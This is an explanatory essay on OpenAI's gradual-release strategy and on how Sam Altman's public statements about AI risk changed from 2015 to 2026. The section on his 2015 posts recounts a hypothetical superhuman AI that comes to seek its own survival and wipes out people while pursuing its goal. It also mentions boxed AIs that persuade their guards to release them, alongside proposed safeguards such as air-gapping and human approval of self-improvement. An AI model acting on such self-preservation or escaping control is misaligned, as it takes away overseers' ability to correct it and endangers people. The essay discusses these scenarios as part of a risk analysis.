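# OpenAI's case for releasing AI gradually as a way to prepare the public for its risks

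## What OpenAI means by iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing a series of AI systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, so that the company and society can learn from each release. OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to a mass audience in late 2022. Since about 2023 its leaders, especially its chief executive, Sam Altman, have defended the practice as safety work, arguing that people and institutions come to understand AI and prepare for its dangers through experience with successive releases. Altman described the danger much more bluntly in 2015 blog posts, where he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

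### The people and the terms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. In OpenAI's anniversary essay *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman dates its public announcement to 11 December 2015 and remembers fifteen people trying to work out how to make progress. He was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches young companies, and he stayed there until 2019, according to OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). Greg Brockman left college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and quit in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. He is now OpenAI's president and, according to Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), was the public face of its biggest launch of 2026. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

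OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but the company's definition has varied. Its 2018 Charter described "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By February 2023 OpenAI had loosened this to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly adds a requirement of at least $100 billion in profit, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* recounts. In September 2026, at the launch of a model called GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

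Altman promised in 2023 that OpenAI would grow more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, but outsiders can hardly check that promise because OpenAI has no fixed idea of where AGI begins.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans. Altman wrote in December 2025 that OpenAI was almost certain to build it within ten years. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. OpenAI's March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* counts an AI as misaligned when its behaviour departs from the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Its examples range from an assistant whose actions have unintended bad effects to one that undermines human control.

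Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) treats the risks of superintelligent systems, which the company aims to build, as "potentially catastrophic". Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Altman said the world would have to live with some bad uses of AI but should not accept catastrophic risks. Iterative deployment fits easily with accepting some bad uses, since a society can learn from a harm it survives, but it is harder to reconcile with rejecting catastrophic risks.

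### The main releases

GPT is the name of OpenAI's main line of language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The list below skips many intermediate versions.

- February 2019: GPT-2, in a reduced form; the full model followed in November.
- June 2020: GPT-3, through an interface for software developers.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: GPT-4.
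- September 2024: o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.
- 27 February 2025: GPT-4.5.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5.
- 23 April 2026: GPT-5.5.
- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra.
- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, aimed at demanding professional work, as Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported.

Iterative deployment refers to the whole series of releases, whereas staged release means publishing a single system in steps, starting with smaller versions or a few users. A company can practise either without the other. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. It did so again with GPT-6 Astra, giving a limited set of organisations access some days before paying subscribers and reserving the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. Altman traces the idea of iterative deployment to the GPT-2 release,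 though Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's later account of that release.

### The case as Altman made it in 2023

Three months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman wrote that AGI could go badly wrong through misuse, drastic accidents or the disruption of society. He noted that some people in the field thought these risks were fictitious, but said OpenAI would operate as if they were existential. He also thought that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable. That left the question of how to develop it, and he wanted as few situations as possible in which developers get only one attempt.

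His proposal works as a loop:

1. The company releases a system weaker than the ones it expects to build later, and gains experience of running it in the real world.
2. People, policymakers and institutions use the system and meet its benefits and its downsides at first hand.
3. They adapt. The economy adjusts, governments write rules, and people work out together what they want from AI while mistakes are still fairly cheap.
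4. The company studies what happened and corrects its methods.
5. It releases a stronger system, and the loop starts again.

Altman gave two main reasons for preferring this to a plan drawn up in advance. First, he expected powerful AI to make the whole world change faster, and thought it "better to adjust to this incrementally". Second, he thought planning in a vacuum was very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and the best decisions would depend on the path the technology took. The second reason seems stronger, because it concerns the limits of forecasting and would hold even for someone who had no interest in AI products.

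Altman set no minimum interval between releases and offered no test of whether people had adapted before the next system came out. The loop lists step five after step three but doesn't require step three to be complete before step five begins. The closest thing to a limit on the pace of releases is a general commitment that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted.

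Altman also wanted more people to use AI because he expected this to spread power, bring in more ideas and improve research. This argument for wide access is separate from the argument for gradual release, which concerns the size of each step. A company could move in small steps with a few hundred testers, or release a huge advance to everybody on the same day. OpenAI's position requires both small steps and many users, and each needs its own evidence.

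### Three claims in one phrase

By March 2025, OpenAI had summarized its case in one sentence. It wrote that steady growth in AI's usefulness lets the world engage with the technology as it evolves, which helps society understand it and adapt, and also provides feedback on its risks and benefits.

One of OpenAI's arguments for iterative deployment is that the public learns about AI by using it. People who have used several generations of a system should have a more realistic idea of what AI can do, and how fast it is changing, than people who have only read about it.

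Another argument for gradual release is that a series of modest shocks gives slow-moving institutions, such as legislatures, schools, courts and employers, more time to respond than a single large one. The measures Altman hoped to see included independent audits of new systems before release and insight for major governments into training runs above a certain size.

The last is that the company learns from users, who find faults and abuses that a laboratory would not have thought to look for. Developers can then build defences into the next system. Altman added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is plausible, but researchers can study a capable model without releasing it, so the case for release has to rest on what only outside use can reveal.

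Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. Users might learn a lot while legislatures do nothing with the extra time. The company might learn from millions of conversations while its users form no view about where the technology is heading. Or the public might learn something false, for instance that AI is only a homework tool that often makes things up, and feel reassured.

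The claim about the public makes iterative deployment a theory of how to communicate risk. The obvious alternative is to warn people about a future AI danger without giving them a system to try, as Altman did in his 2015 posts. In *Ten years*, by contrast, he explained that OpenAI had released early versions of the technology so that people could "form intuitions". People who have used the technology can judge a warning partly from their own experience, instead of relying only on their trust in the person giving it.

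Gradual release can prepare people for catastrophic risk, however, only if they can learn about a much stronger system from what they notice in a weak one. Altman does not state this premise. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a reference learns that chatbots invent references. It is much less clear that the student learns anything about an AI able to resist human control, since the chatbot shows no sign of that ability.

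All three claims also depend on progress being gradual, as OpenAI acknowledges. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, it reasoned, the only option is to practise for that moment and treat present systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Whether a launch looks prudent or reckless can therefore depend on how the observer expects AI to progress, which is how OpenAI explains the divided reaction to ChatGPT.

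In his 2023 essay, Altman thought a slower takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, would be easier to make safe. But he also thought that AGI might speed up its own development, and that even if the transition started slowly, its final stages would probably go quickly. If he is right, the feedback loop of iterative deployment will have the least time to run when the stakes are highest, and its early rounds, however instructive, will be a poor guide to the last ones.

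### How the wording changed

In 2023 OpenAI mainly argued that gradual release would let society get used to AI a little at a time. In January 2025 Altman went further, writing on his blog that gradually releasing an AI system into the world is the best way to make it safe. Release is now supposed to improve the system as well as prepare people for it.

In November 2025, OpenAI began to emphasize a different word, resilience. It called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" and compared it to cybersecurity, a field that grew up around the internet and reduced its dangers to a level society could live with. The company described two schools of thought. One expects AI to spread like earlier technologies, giving people a chance to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to arrive at a speed humanity has never seen, in which case ordinary regulation may not be able to do much. OpenAI wanted the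 resilience ecosystem in either case. This changed its reasoning, because its earlier argument for deployment relied on the first view being correct.

In *Our principles*, a statement of April 2026, Altman (2026) listed five principles and placed iterative deployment under the fourth, resilience, which he described as an expansion of the older strategy. He wrote that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability. His examples, much darker than those of 2023, were a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen and models that are increasingly skilled at cyberattacks. He proposed defences that work against any pathogen and a rapid effort to use the same models to secure critical software, neither of which would come about simply because people had used a chatbot.

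Altman wrote, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy." He said OpenAI also had to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment, and he expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. This caveat makes the position easier to defend but harder to test, because if a release goes badly, a defender can say that the other strategies were supposed to catch the problem.

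Two months later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, defined AI resilience as the organisations, systems and individuals that a society could put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruption by AI. They compared it to the seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that developed around the car. The comparison suits iterative deployment well, perhaps better than they intended, because most of those protections came after cars were already on the roads. Societies could learn in that order because no single crash threatened everyone.

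Altman nevertheless repeated the shorter version of the argument at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. He again defended iterative deployment and presented contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the newspaper's account. That is hard to reconcile with the April caveat, unless "contact with reality" includes laboratory research. Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Gradual release sets no such limit, since each round of the loop ends with a stronger system.

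## What Altman wrote about AI risk from 2015 to early 2026

In early 2015, about nine months before OpenAI's public announcement, Altman asked governments to control the development of what he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He was then running Y Combinator and had no AI company of his own to defend. He returned to the subject often over the next eleven years. This section compares his texts by the danger he names, how likely he thinks it is, what he wants done about it, and the role he gives to releases.

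### Why Altman feared superhuman AI in 2015

Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* for readers who did not yet fear the technology. He had planned to write only about what to do, but after showing drafts to a few people he found that he had to explain the danger first. He called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate, but such a virus would be unlikely to kill everyone, and SMI could. Most of the other big threats also already had plenty of people worrying about them. He therefore seems to have ranked SMI first because it could destroy humanity completely and few people took it seriously, more than because he thought it was highly likely to do so.

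Altman didn't think the machine had to be evil. He found it more probable that SMI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out on the way to some other goal. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build most machine intelligence to optimise something, which Altman calls a fitness function.
2. Programs often achieve their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. He had learned this as a student in Stanford's AI lab.
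3. Most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that people are using.
4. Survival helps with many goals, so a program may come to seek it even if no one asks it to. Altman expected that someone would probably ask it to anyway.
5. A machine that seeks to survive could clearly benefit from there being no people.

He compared this to people washing their hands because bacteria get in the way of their plans, without any ill will towards the bacteria.

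The argument explains the machine's motive but does much less to show that the machine could succeed. Altman mostly treats that ability as part of what "superhuman" means, and the post offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that intelligence alone confers so much power. He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for more on the subject.

Altman gave no number for the risk, but he was gloomy. He asked how people could survive the development of SMI and answered, "It may not be possible." One of his four favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien life, was that biological intelligence always eventually creates machine intelligence, which destroys it and then for some reason hides.

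He also thought the danger might arrive suddenly, because he saw machine intelligence progressing as a double exponential. Human-written programs and computing power were already improving exponentially, and software that improves itself would add another exponential on top. An exponential that starts at 1 and doubles at every step reaches 32 after five steps, while a double exponential that starts at 2 and is squared at every step passes four billion. On a curve like that, development could look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical".

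Altman offered no data for this curve, and in the same sentence he allowed that progress might instead be gradual and "we may barely perceive it happening". Either way, the public would not have much chance to learn from experience, because progress would be too fast to learn from or too gradual to notice. By 2023 he was treating gradual progress as what lets people notice and adapt.

Other passages in the post also fit poorly with his later view. Altman complained of a "bad habit" of redefining machine intelligence whenever a program gets really good at something, as people had done with chess, the quiz show Jeopardy and self-driving cars, so that the field never seems to be getting anywhere. This habit would make it harder to teach people through a series of AI achievements. He also thought that people could learn little from weak systems about how close strong ones were, writing that "we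 could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." Human and chimpanzee brains look much alike but differ wildly in what they can do, so he thought human intelligence might emerge from a few simple algorithms with enough computing power.

He ended by calling it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that SMI would be very dangerous but was either never coming or certainly far off.

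### The regulation Altman proposed

Altman's follow-up, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called for the United States and every other government to regulate the development of SMI. It appeared in the first week of March 2015, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Elon Musk and Bill Gates had also recently commented publicly on AI, as VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* pointed out. Altman generally thought that governments over-regulated technology, but he made an exception here because the survival of humanity was in question. He thought the United States would need a new agency, because its government had "broken all trust with the tech community".

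He wanted the rules to cover people who deliberately misuse machine intelligence, for instance to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, as well as accidents in which SMI behaves unpredictably. The plan had five parts:

1. Regulators would watch for groups that were training significant machine intelligence or getting help from it. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose their methods.
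2. Beyond some checkpoint, developers would have to follow safeguards. Altman suggested working only on computers with no outside connection, having a person approve each round of software that improves itself, and letting third parties review parts of the code.
3. The first SMI would have to obey certain operating rules. It could do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it should detect other SMI under development without acting against it, and beyond that it should have no effect on the world.
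4. Governments would give generous research funding to groups that complied, especially for safety work.
5. Governments would set up a longer-term framework for coexisting with SMI. The most optimistic version Altman could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

Altman thought the safeguards in the second part would probably stop only accidental errors, since "humans will always be the weak link in the strategy". He cited thought experiments in which an AI in a box persuades its guard to let it out. He also acknowledged that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules in the third part, so he wanted a lot of technical research to start immediately. He described the research behind the safeguards as "almost entirely separate" from the work of getting existing machine intelligence to function.

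Altman answered some obvious objections to regulation. A lone genius in a garage might ignore the law, but he thought a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to build SMI, and that most investors and large companies don't want to break major laws. Others worried that regulation would push the work abroad, but Altman didn't think "a little bit of regulation" would outweigh American companies' head start and talent. That answer depends on the regulation staying light, and some of his own proposals, such as a rule that the first SMI must do almost nothing, don't look light.

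Altman could see a good outcome in which SMI solves many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case". He thought SMI was probably still decades away. In a footnote he suggested estimating the date by guessing when computers will be able to simulate the brain's signals and, which is harder, when the algorithms will be ready. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and an average neuron fires about five times a second, which gives roughly 500 trillion signals a second. Altman said that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had already done better than he expected.

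Altman's 2015 proposals do not involve public releases. Regulators would see demonstrations, but the public would not try anything for itself. The rule that the first SMI should have no effect on the world is close to the opposite of a product launch. One can support both releasing weak systems widely and confining strong ones, and Altman came close to saying so in 2023. In 2015 he didn't think of public use as a source of safety, or at least didn't mention it.

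Three months after the second post, he put the point more crudely in an interview at a conference run by Airbnb: "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." He added that in the meantime there would be great companies. Asked what he would do if he were President Obama, he said he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research on AI safety. He had also just invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, calculated that $100 billion was roughly 10,000 times the size of the grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks.

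The remark about the end of the world sounds like a joke, so it would be unwise to infer a probability from it. The spending figure is more informative, because someone who would devote that much public money to safety research presumably doesn't expect the problem to resolve itself as companies sell products.

### Warnings and releases side by side in 2023

By January 2023 Altman was running the company behind ChatGPT, which had drawn a million users within days. At a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January, he described the good case for AI as so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it". He then said, "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us." A worst case is only one end of a range, and Altman gave no odds, though Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, took the two remarks together to mean that he saw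 the future as a toss-up. The second remark does show that, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Altman was still willing to talk publicly to investors about everyone dying.

In February he set out the case for gradual release in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he also promised that the company would operate "as if these risks are existential". Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do so too. He described the stakes as "boundless downside and boundless upside" and thought success was far from guaranteed. This isn't obviously milder than his 2015 posts, but the balance has shifted. In 2015 he treated a good outcome as possible but not the default, whereas here he gave the upside and downside equal weight and didn't say which was more likely.

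His proposals still included outside control. Besides audits, he thought it might become important for independent reviewers to look at future systems before training started, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. He wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. He also said the cap on OpenAI's shareholder returns kept the company from having a profit motive to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous."

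The bigger change was in how Altman thought safety research gets done. In 2015 he had thought that work on safeguards was almost entirely separate from work on making AI function. In the 2023 essay he called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, because progress on one often required progress on the other. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. His short-term plan was to use AI to help people evaluate the output of more complex models. If the 2023 view is right, researchers can't do much of the safety work before somebody builds a powerful system, as the 2015 view would allow, and a company that builds one can reasonably describe that as a contribution to safety. Altman didn't say what had changed his mind, beyond reporting that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

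On 22 May Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder who was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and wrote, "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive."

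They made three proposals. The leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability grows each year. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, should be able to inspect any effort above a certain threshold, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. And someone had to find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three men called "an open research question".

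This is the closest Altman came to reviving the programme of 2015, and it includes a new agency, this time an international one. It is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, which is reactive by design. Altman and his two co-authors avoided the conflict by treating current systems separately. They thought existing AI was about as risky as other internet technologies, and they didn't want licences or audits for models below "a significant capability threshold". The public could then keep learning from ordinary products while inspectors dealt with the dangerous ones.

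That position is coherent, but it depends on a threshold, and they didn't say where it lies. Each OpenAI release is a step towards that threshold and makes the next one look normal. Without an agreed threshold, a company could keep applying the rules for ordinary products well after those rules stopped being appropriate.

They also argued for building superintelligence despite the risks. They said it would lead to a much better world, and that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Altman had made no such argument in 2015, when he mostly assumed that SMI would come at some point.

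Eight days later Altman signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, also signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). So did Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whom Altman had thanked in 2015 for reading drafts of his posts. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories.

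The statement is a highly abstract warning. It gives no probability, mechanism or policy, and doesn't mention releasing products. The organisers kept it short because they wanted to show that many experts shared the concern, and a longer text would have lost signatures. Altman signed it, putting his name to a warning of "extinction", when ChatGPT was six months old and GPT-4 had been out for eleven weeks. His warnings therefore continued alongside OpenAI's releases for most of 2023.

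### The gentler essays of 2024 and 2025

Sixteen months later, Altman (2024) took a very different tone in *The Intelligence Age*. He thought superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", which is roughly eight years if "a few" means three. In 2015 he had said decades. Despite the shorter timeline, he wrote mainly about prosperity, with virtual tutors for children, better healthcare, and eventually space colonies and the discovery of all of physics.

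Altman wrote that the new age would bring "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and wouldn't be an entirely positive story. His examples were disruption in labour markets, where he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and a shortage of computing power, which could make AI something that wars get fought over and that mostly serves the rich. He wanted more chips and energy to avoid the shortage. The words "alignment" and "safety" don't appear in the essay. The closest it comes to discussing them is a general assurance: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems."

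In 2015 Altman wrote that things could get out of control very quickly because software could improve itself. But in 2024 he looked forward to AI systems so good that they would "help us make better next-generation systems", and listed this as a benefit. He gave no reason for thinking that the old worry had gone away.

Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that Altman didn't bother to counter the fear, which many experts still held, that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. It also pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly about to raise around $6 billion. Altman made no safety argument for releases in the essay either; he wanted AI in as many hands as possible for the sake of prosperity and fairness.

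Altman repeated that argument in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, calling gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe. Much of the essay concerns OpenAI's rapid growth, from about 100 million to more than 300 million weekly users, and his brief dismissal in November 2023. He mentioned alignment once, writing that he wanted OpenAI to lead the world in safety and alignment research and to guide that work with what it learned from people's use of its products. He named no particular danger, though he wrote of "the need to act with great care". He also announced that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence.

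These two claims are hard to reconcile. If release is the best way to make a system safe, it is unclear how this would work for a system that might be dangerous the first time anyone uses it, and Altman was announcing a project to build one. In his 2023 texts, he had at least acknowledged that superintelligence needed special treatment.

Altman's *Three Observations* followed in February 2025, as world leaders met in Paris for a summit on AI, a coincidence that BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) remarked on. The observations are about economics:

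- The intelligence of a model is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds about the same amount of intelligence.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months.
- The social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

The first observation, that spending more money brings "continuous and predictable gains", supports the argument for gradual release. If Altman is right, progress is steady enough for a company to see roughly what its next model will be able to do. The third observation counts against the argument. Smooth growth in ability could still affect the world abruptly, because each step is worth so much more than the one before. Altman concluded from this that there was no reason for investment to stop, and did not discuss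 what it meant for the time society has to adapt.

In *Three Observations*, Altman warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and that authoritarian governments could use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. He mentioned safety mainly as something to trade off against individual empowerment. He expected some unpopular limits for the sake of AGI safety but thought the general trend should be towards empowerment. He did not mention alignment. He thought launching products "early and often" would give society and the technology time to evolve together. In 2015 he had seen the state as the main protection against dangerous AI, but ten years later he treated authoritarian states as one of the main dangers and wide access to AI as the protection.

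In June 2025, Altman returned to alignment in *The Gentle Singularity*. He began by declaring that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Near the end, he suggested a path forward that started with "Solve the alignment problem", by which he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

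This is a stronger statement about alignment than anything in the previous three essays. It also puts the guarantee of alignment before wide distribution, whereas *Reflections* treats release as the way a system becomes safe. The two positions could be reconciled if releasing weaker systems helps to solve alignment for stronger ones, but Altman didn't explain this or indicate what would happen if alignment couldn't be guaranteed.

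His example of misalignment was also much milder than the indifferent machine of 2015. It was the social media feed, which predicts people's short-term preferences well enough to keep them scrolling against their long-term ones. But he also wrote that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm, which counts against wide release, or at least careless release.

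Altman also directly answered the old fear of a sudden jump, whether or not he had his earlier post in mind. Exponential progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He argued that people who would have found 2025 incredible in 2020 had lived through the change without much trouble. He expected them to adjust to superintelligence in the same way, since "wonders become routine, and then table stakes".

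That observation probably describes how people felt accurately, but it isn't necessarily reassuring. People who get used to each new ability may be adapting to it, or they may have stopped paying attention. Altman had the second possibility in mind in 2015 when he wrote that people might barely perceive the change. Smooth progress also doesn't show whether the systems it leads to will be safe.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman had made much the same point ten years earlier, when he wrote that the good outcome was not the default.

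### Why the softening was uneven

Altman continued to voice fears about AI after the calmer *The Gentle Singularity*. Six weeks later, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he called AI a "weird emergent thing" and said that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*). In an October interview, he told Cowen (2025, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*) that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. That fear poses a particular problem for a strategy of wide release, since an AI that changes people's minds without anyone intending it will presumably affect more people as its use spreads.

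In November 2025 OpenAI returned to plainer language in *AI progress and recommendations*, a statement published under the company's name rather than Altman's. OpenAI treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study such systems more carefully as they got closer to improving themselves. It also considered it obvious that developers must be able to "robustly align and control" a superintelligent system before they deploy it. *The Gentle Singularity* had also made alignment a condition for release, and OpenAI admitted that meeting this condition would take more technical work.

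OpenAI gave no probability, and it left open who would decide on a slowdown and on what evidence. As in 2023, it asked for minimal new regulation of AI at around current levels. Still, it said considerably more about risk than Altman had in his own essays over the previous year.

In the same statement, three years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI wrote that most of the world "still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search", and it called the gap between how most people were using AI and what AI could do "immense". It considered its systems closer to 80 per cent than 20 per cent of the way to an AI researcher, and expected them to make more significant discoveries from 2028. If the public was still so far behind, three years of successive releases had not given most people an accurate picture of the technology. The releases may have given people a better picture than they would otherwise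 have had, but that is harder to measure.

At an investment conference on 11 March 2026, Altman admitted that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). In *Our principles*, published the following month, he listed "preventing catastrophic harm" among OpenAI's responsibilities and wanted the company to err on the side of caution when uncertain, then relax constraints as evidence came in. He warned that the behaviour of AI systems would become harder to predict. He also worried about power, and contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which control is spread among people.

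Altman's examples, pathogens and cyberattacks, both involve people misusing AI, and he did not return to the scenario of a machine that wipes people out through indifference. He also called OpenAI's earlier nervousness about publishing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". One harmless release is weak evidence about the next, much stronger one, and caution that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been sensible at the time. But the remark helps to explain his attitude, because he believes experience has proved at least one warning about AI wrong.

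By September 2026 he was telling Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

The main texts up to April 2026 compare as follows.

| Text | Danger named | How likely | What to do | Part of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015: *Machine intelligence*, part 1 and part 2 | Indifferent SMI kills everyone; misuse; accidents | No number; good outcome "not the default case" | Regulation, a new agency, safety research | None |
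| June 2015: remarks in Galef | End of the world | "Probably most likely", perhaps in jest | $100 billion for safety research | None |
| January 2023: remark in Bove | "Lights-out for all of us" | Worst case, no odds | Nothing specific | None |
| February 2023: *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Misaligned superintelligence; autocratic control; misuse | No number; act as if existential | New alignment methods, audits, possible limits on computing power | Central |
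| 22 May 2023: *Governance of superintelligence* | Existential risk | A possibility | International inspectors, capped growth, research on safety | Free for today's systems, restricted above a threshold |
| 30 May 2023: *Statement on AI Risk* | Extinction | Not stated | Make it a global priority | None |
| September 2024: *The Intelligence Age* | Job disruption; scarce computing power | Some downsides certain | More chips and energy; alignment absent | Wide access, for prosperity |
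| January 2025: *Reflections* | None in particular | Not stated | Great care; alignment research guided by use | The best way to make AI safe |
| February 2025: *Three Observations* | Mass surveillance; capital outweighing labour | Surveillance a "likely path" | Empower individuals; alignment absent | Early and often, so society can adapt |
| June 2025: *The Gentle Singularity* | Small misalignments at scale; lost jobs; concentrated power | Some things "will go really wrong" | Solve alignment, then spread access | Wide access after alignment |
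| November 2025: *AI progress and recommendations* | Catastrophe from superintelligence | "Potentially", no number | Shared standards, resilience, possibly a slowdown | None for superintelligence without alignment and control |
| April 2026: *Our principles* | Pathogens; cyberattacks; concentrated power | Not stated | Society-wide defences, alignment work, possible pauses | One safety strategy among several |

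## Whether using AI teaches the public more than warnings do

Altman's early warnings did not persuade everyone who heard them. StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) is a transcript of the January 2023 investors' event where he described the worst case as lights-out for everybody. In it, the interviewer recalls that when the two spoke three years earlier, Altman told the audience what was coming and they thought he was being hyperbolic, but he was "dead serious". An audience member later admits to having been highly sceptical at that earlier talk. These remarks are probably the plainest early comparison between telling people about AI and letting them try it.

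### What Altman compared gradual release with

Altman himself compared gradual release with a sudden one. He told the interviewer that the most responsible course was to put AI out very gradually, so that people, institutions and policymakers would be "feeling the technology" and would find out early what it could and couldn't do, rather than to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". He wanted society to start on problems such as cheating at school while the stakes were "still relatively low". New York's public schools had just restricted ChatGPT, and he thought the teachers' reaction was probably a preview of what many other fields would go through. He also said covid had shown him that society could adapt to massive changes faster than he had expected. That slightly weakens the case for going slowly, but he still preferred a gradual approach because he expected the economic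 impact to be so large.

The surprise at ChatGPT complicates this theory. Altman said the surprise confused him, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to developers about two and a half years before, and developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for roughly ten months. He felt that the step up to ChatGPT "should have been predictable" and wanted to work out why he had misjudged it. Part of his answer was that people wanted to talk to these models, and nobody outside OpenAI had built a good way to do it. The public could in principle have formed intuitions about language models from 2020 onwards, but very few people did. If Altman is right, what people learn depends heavily on the form a release takes.

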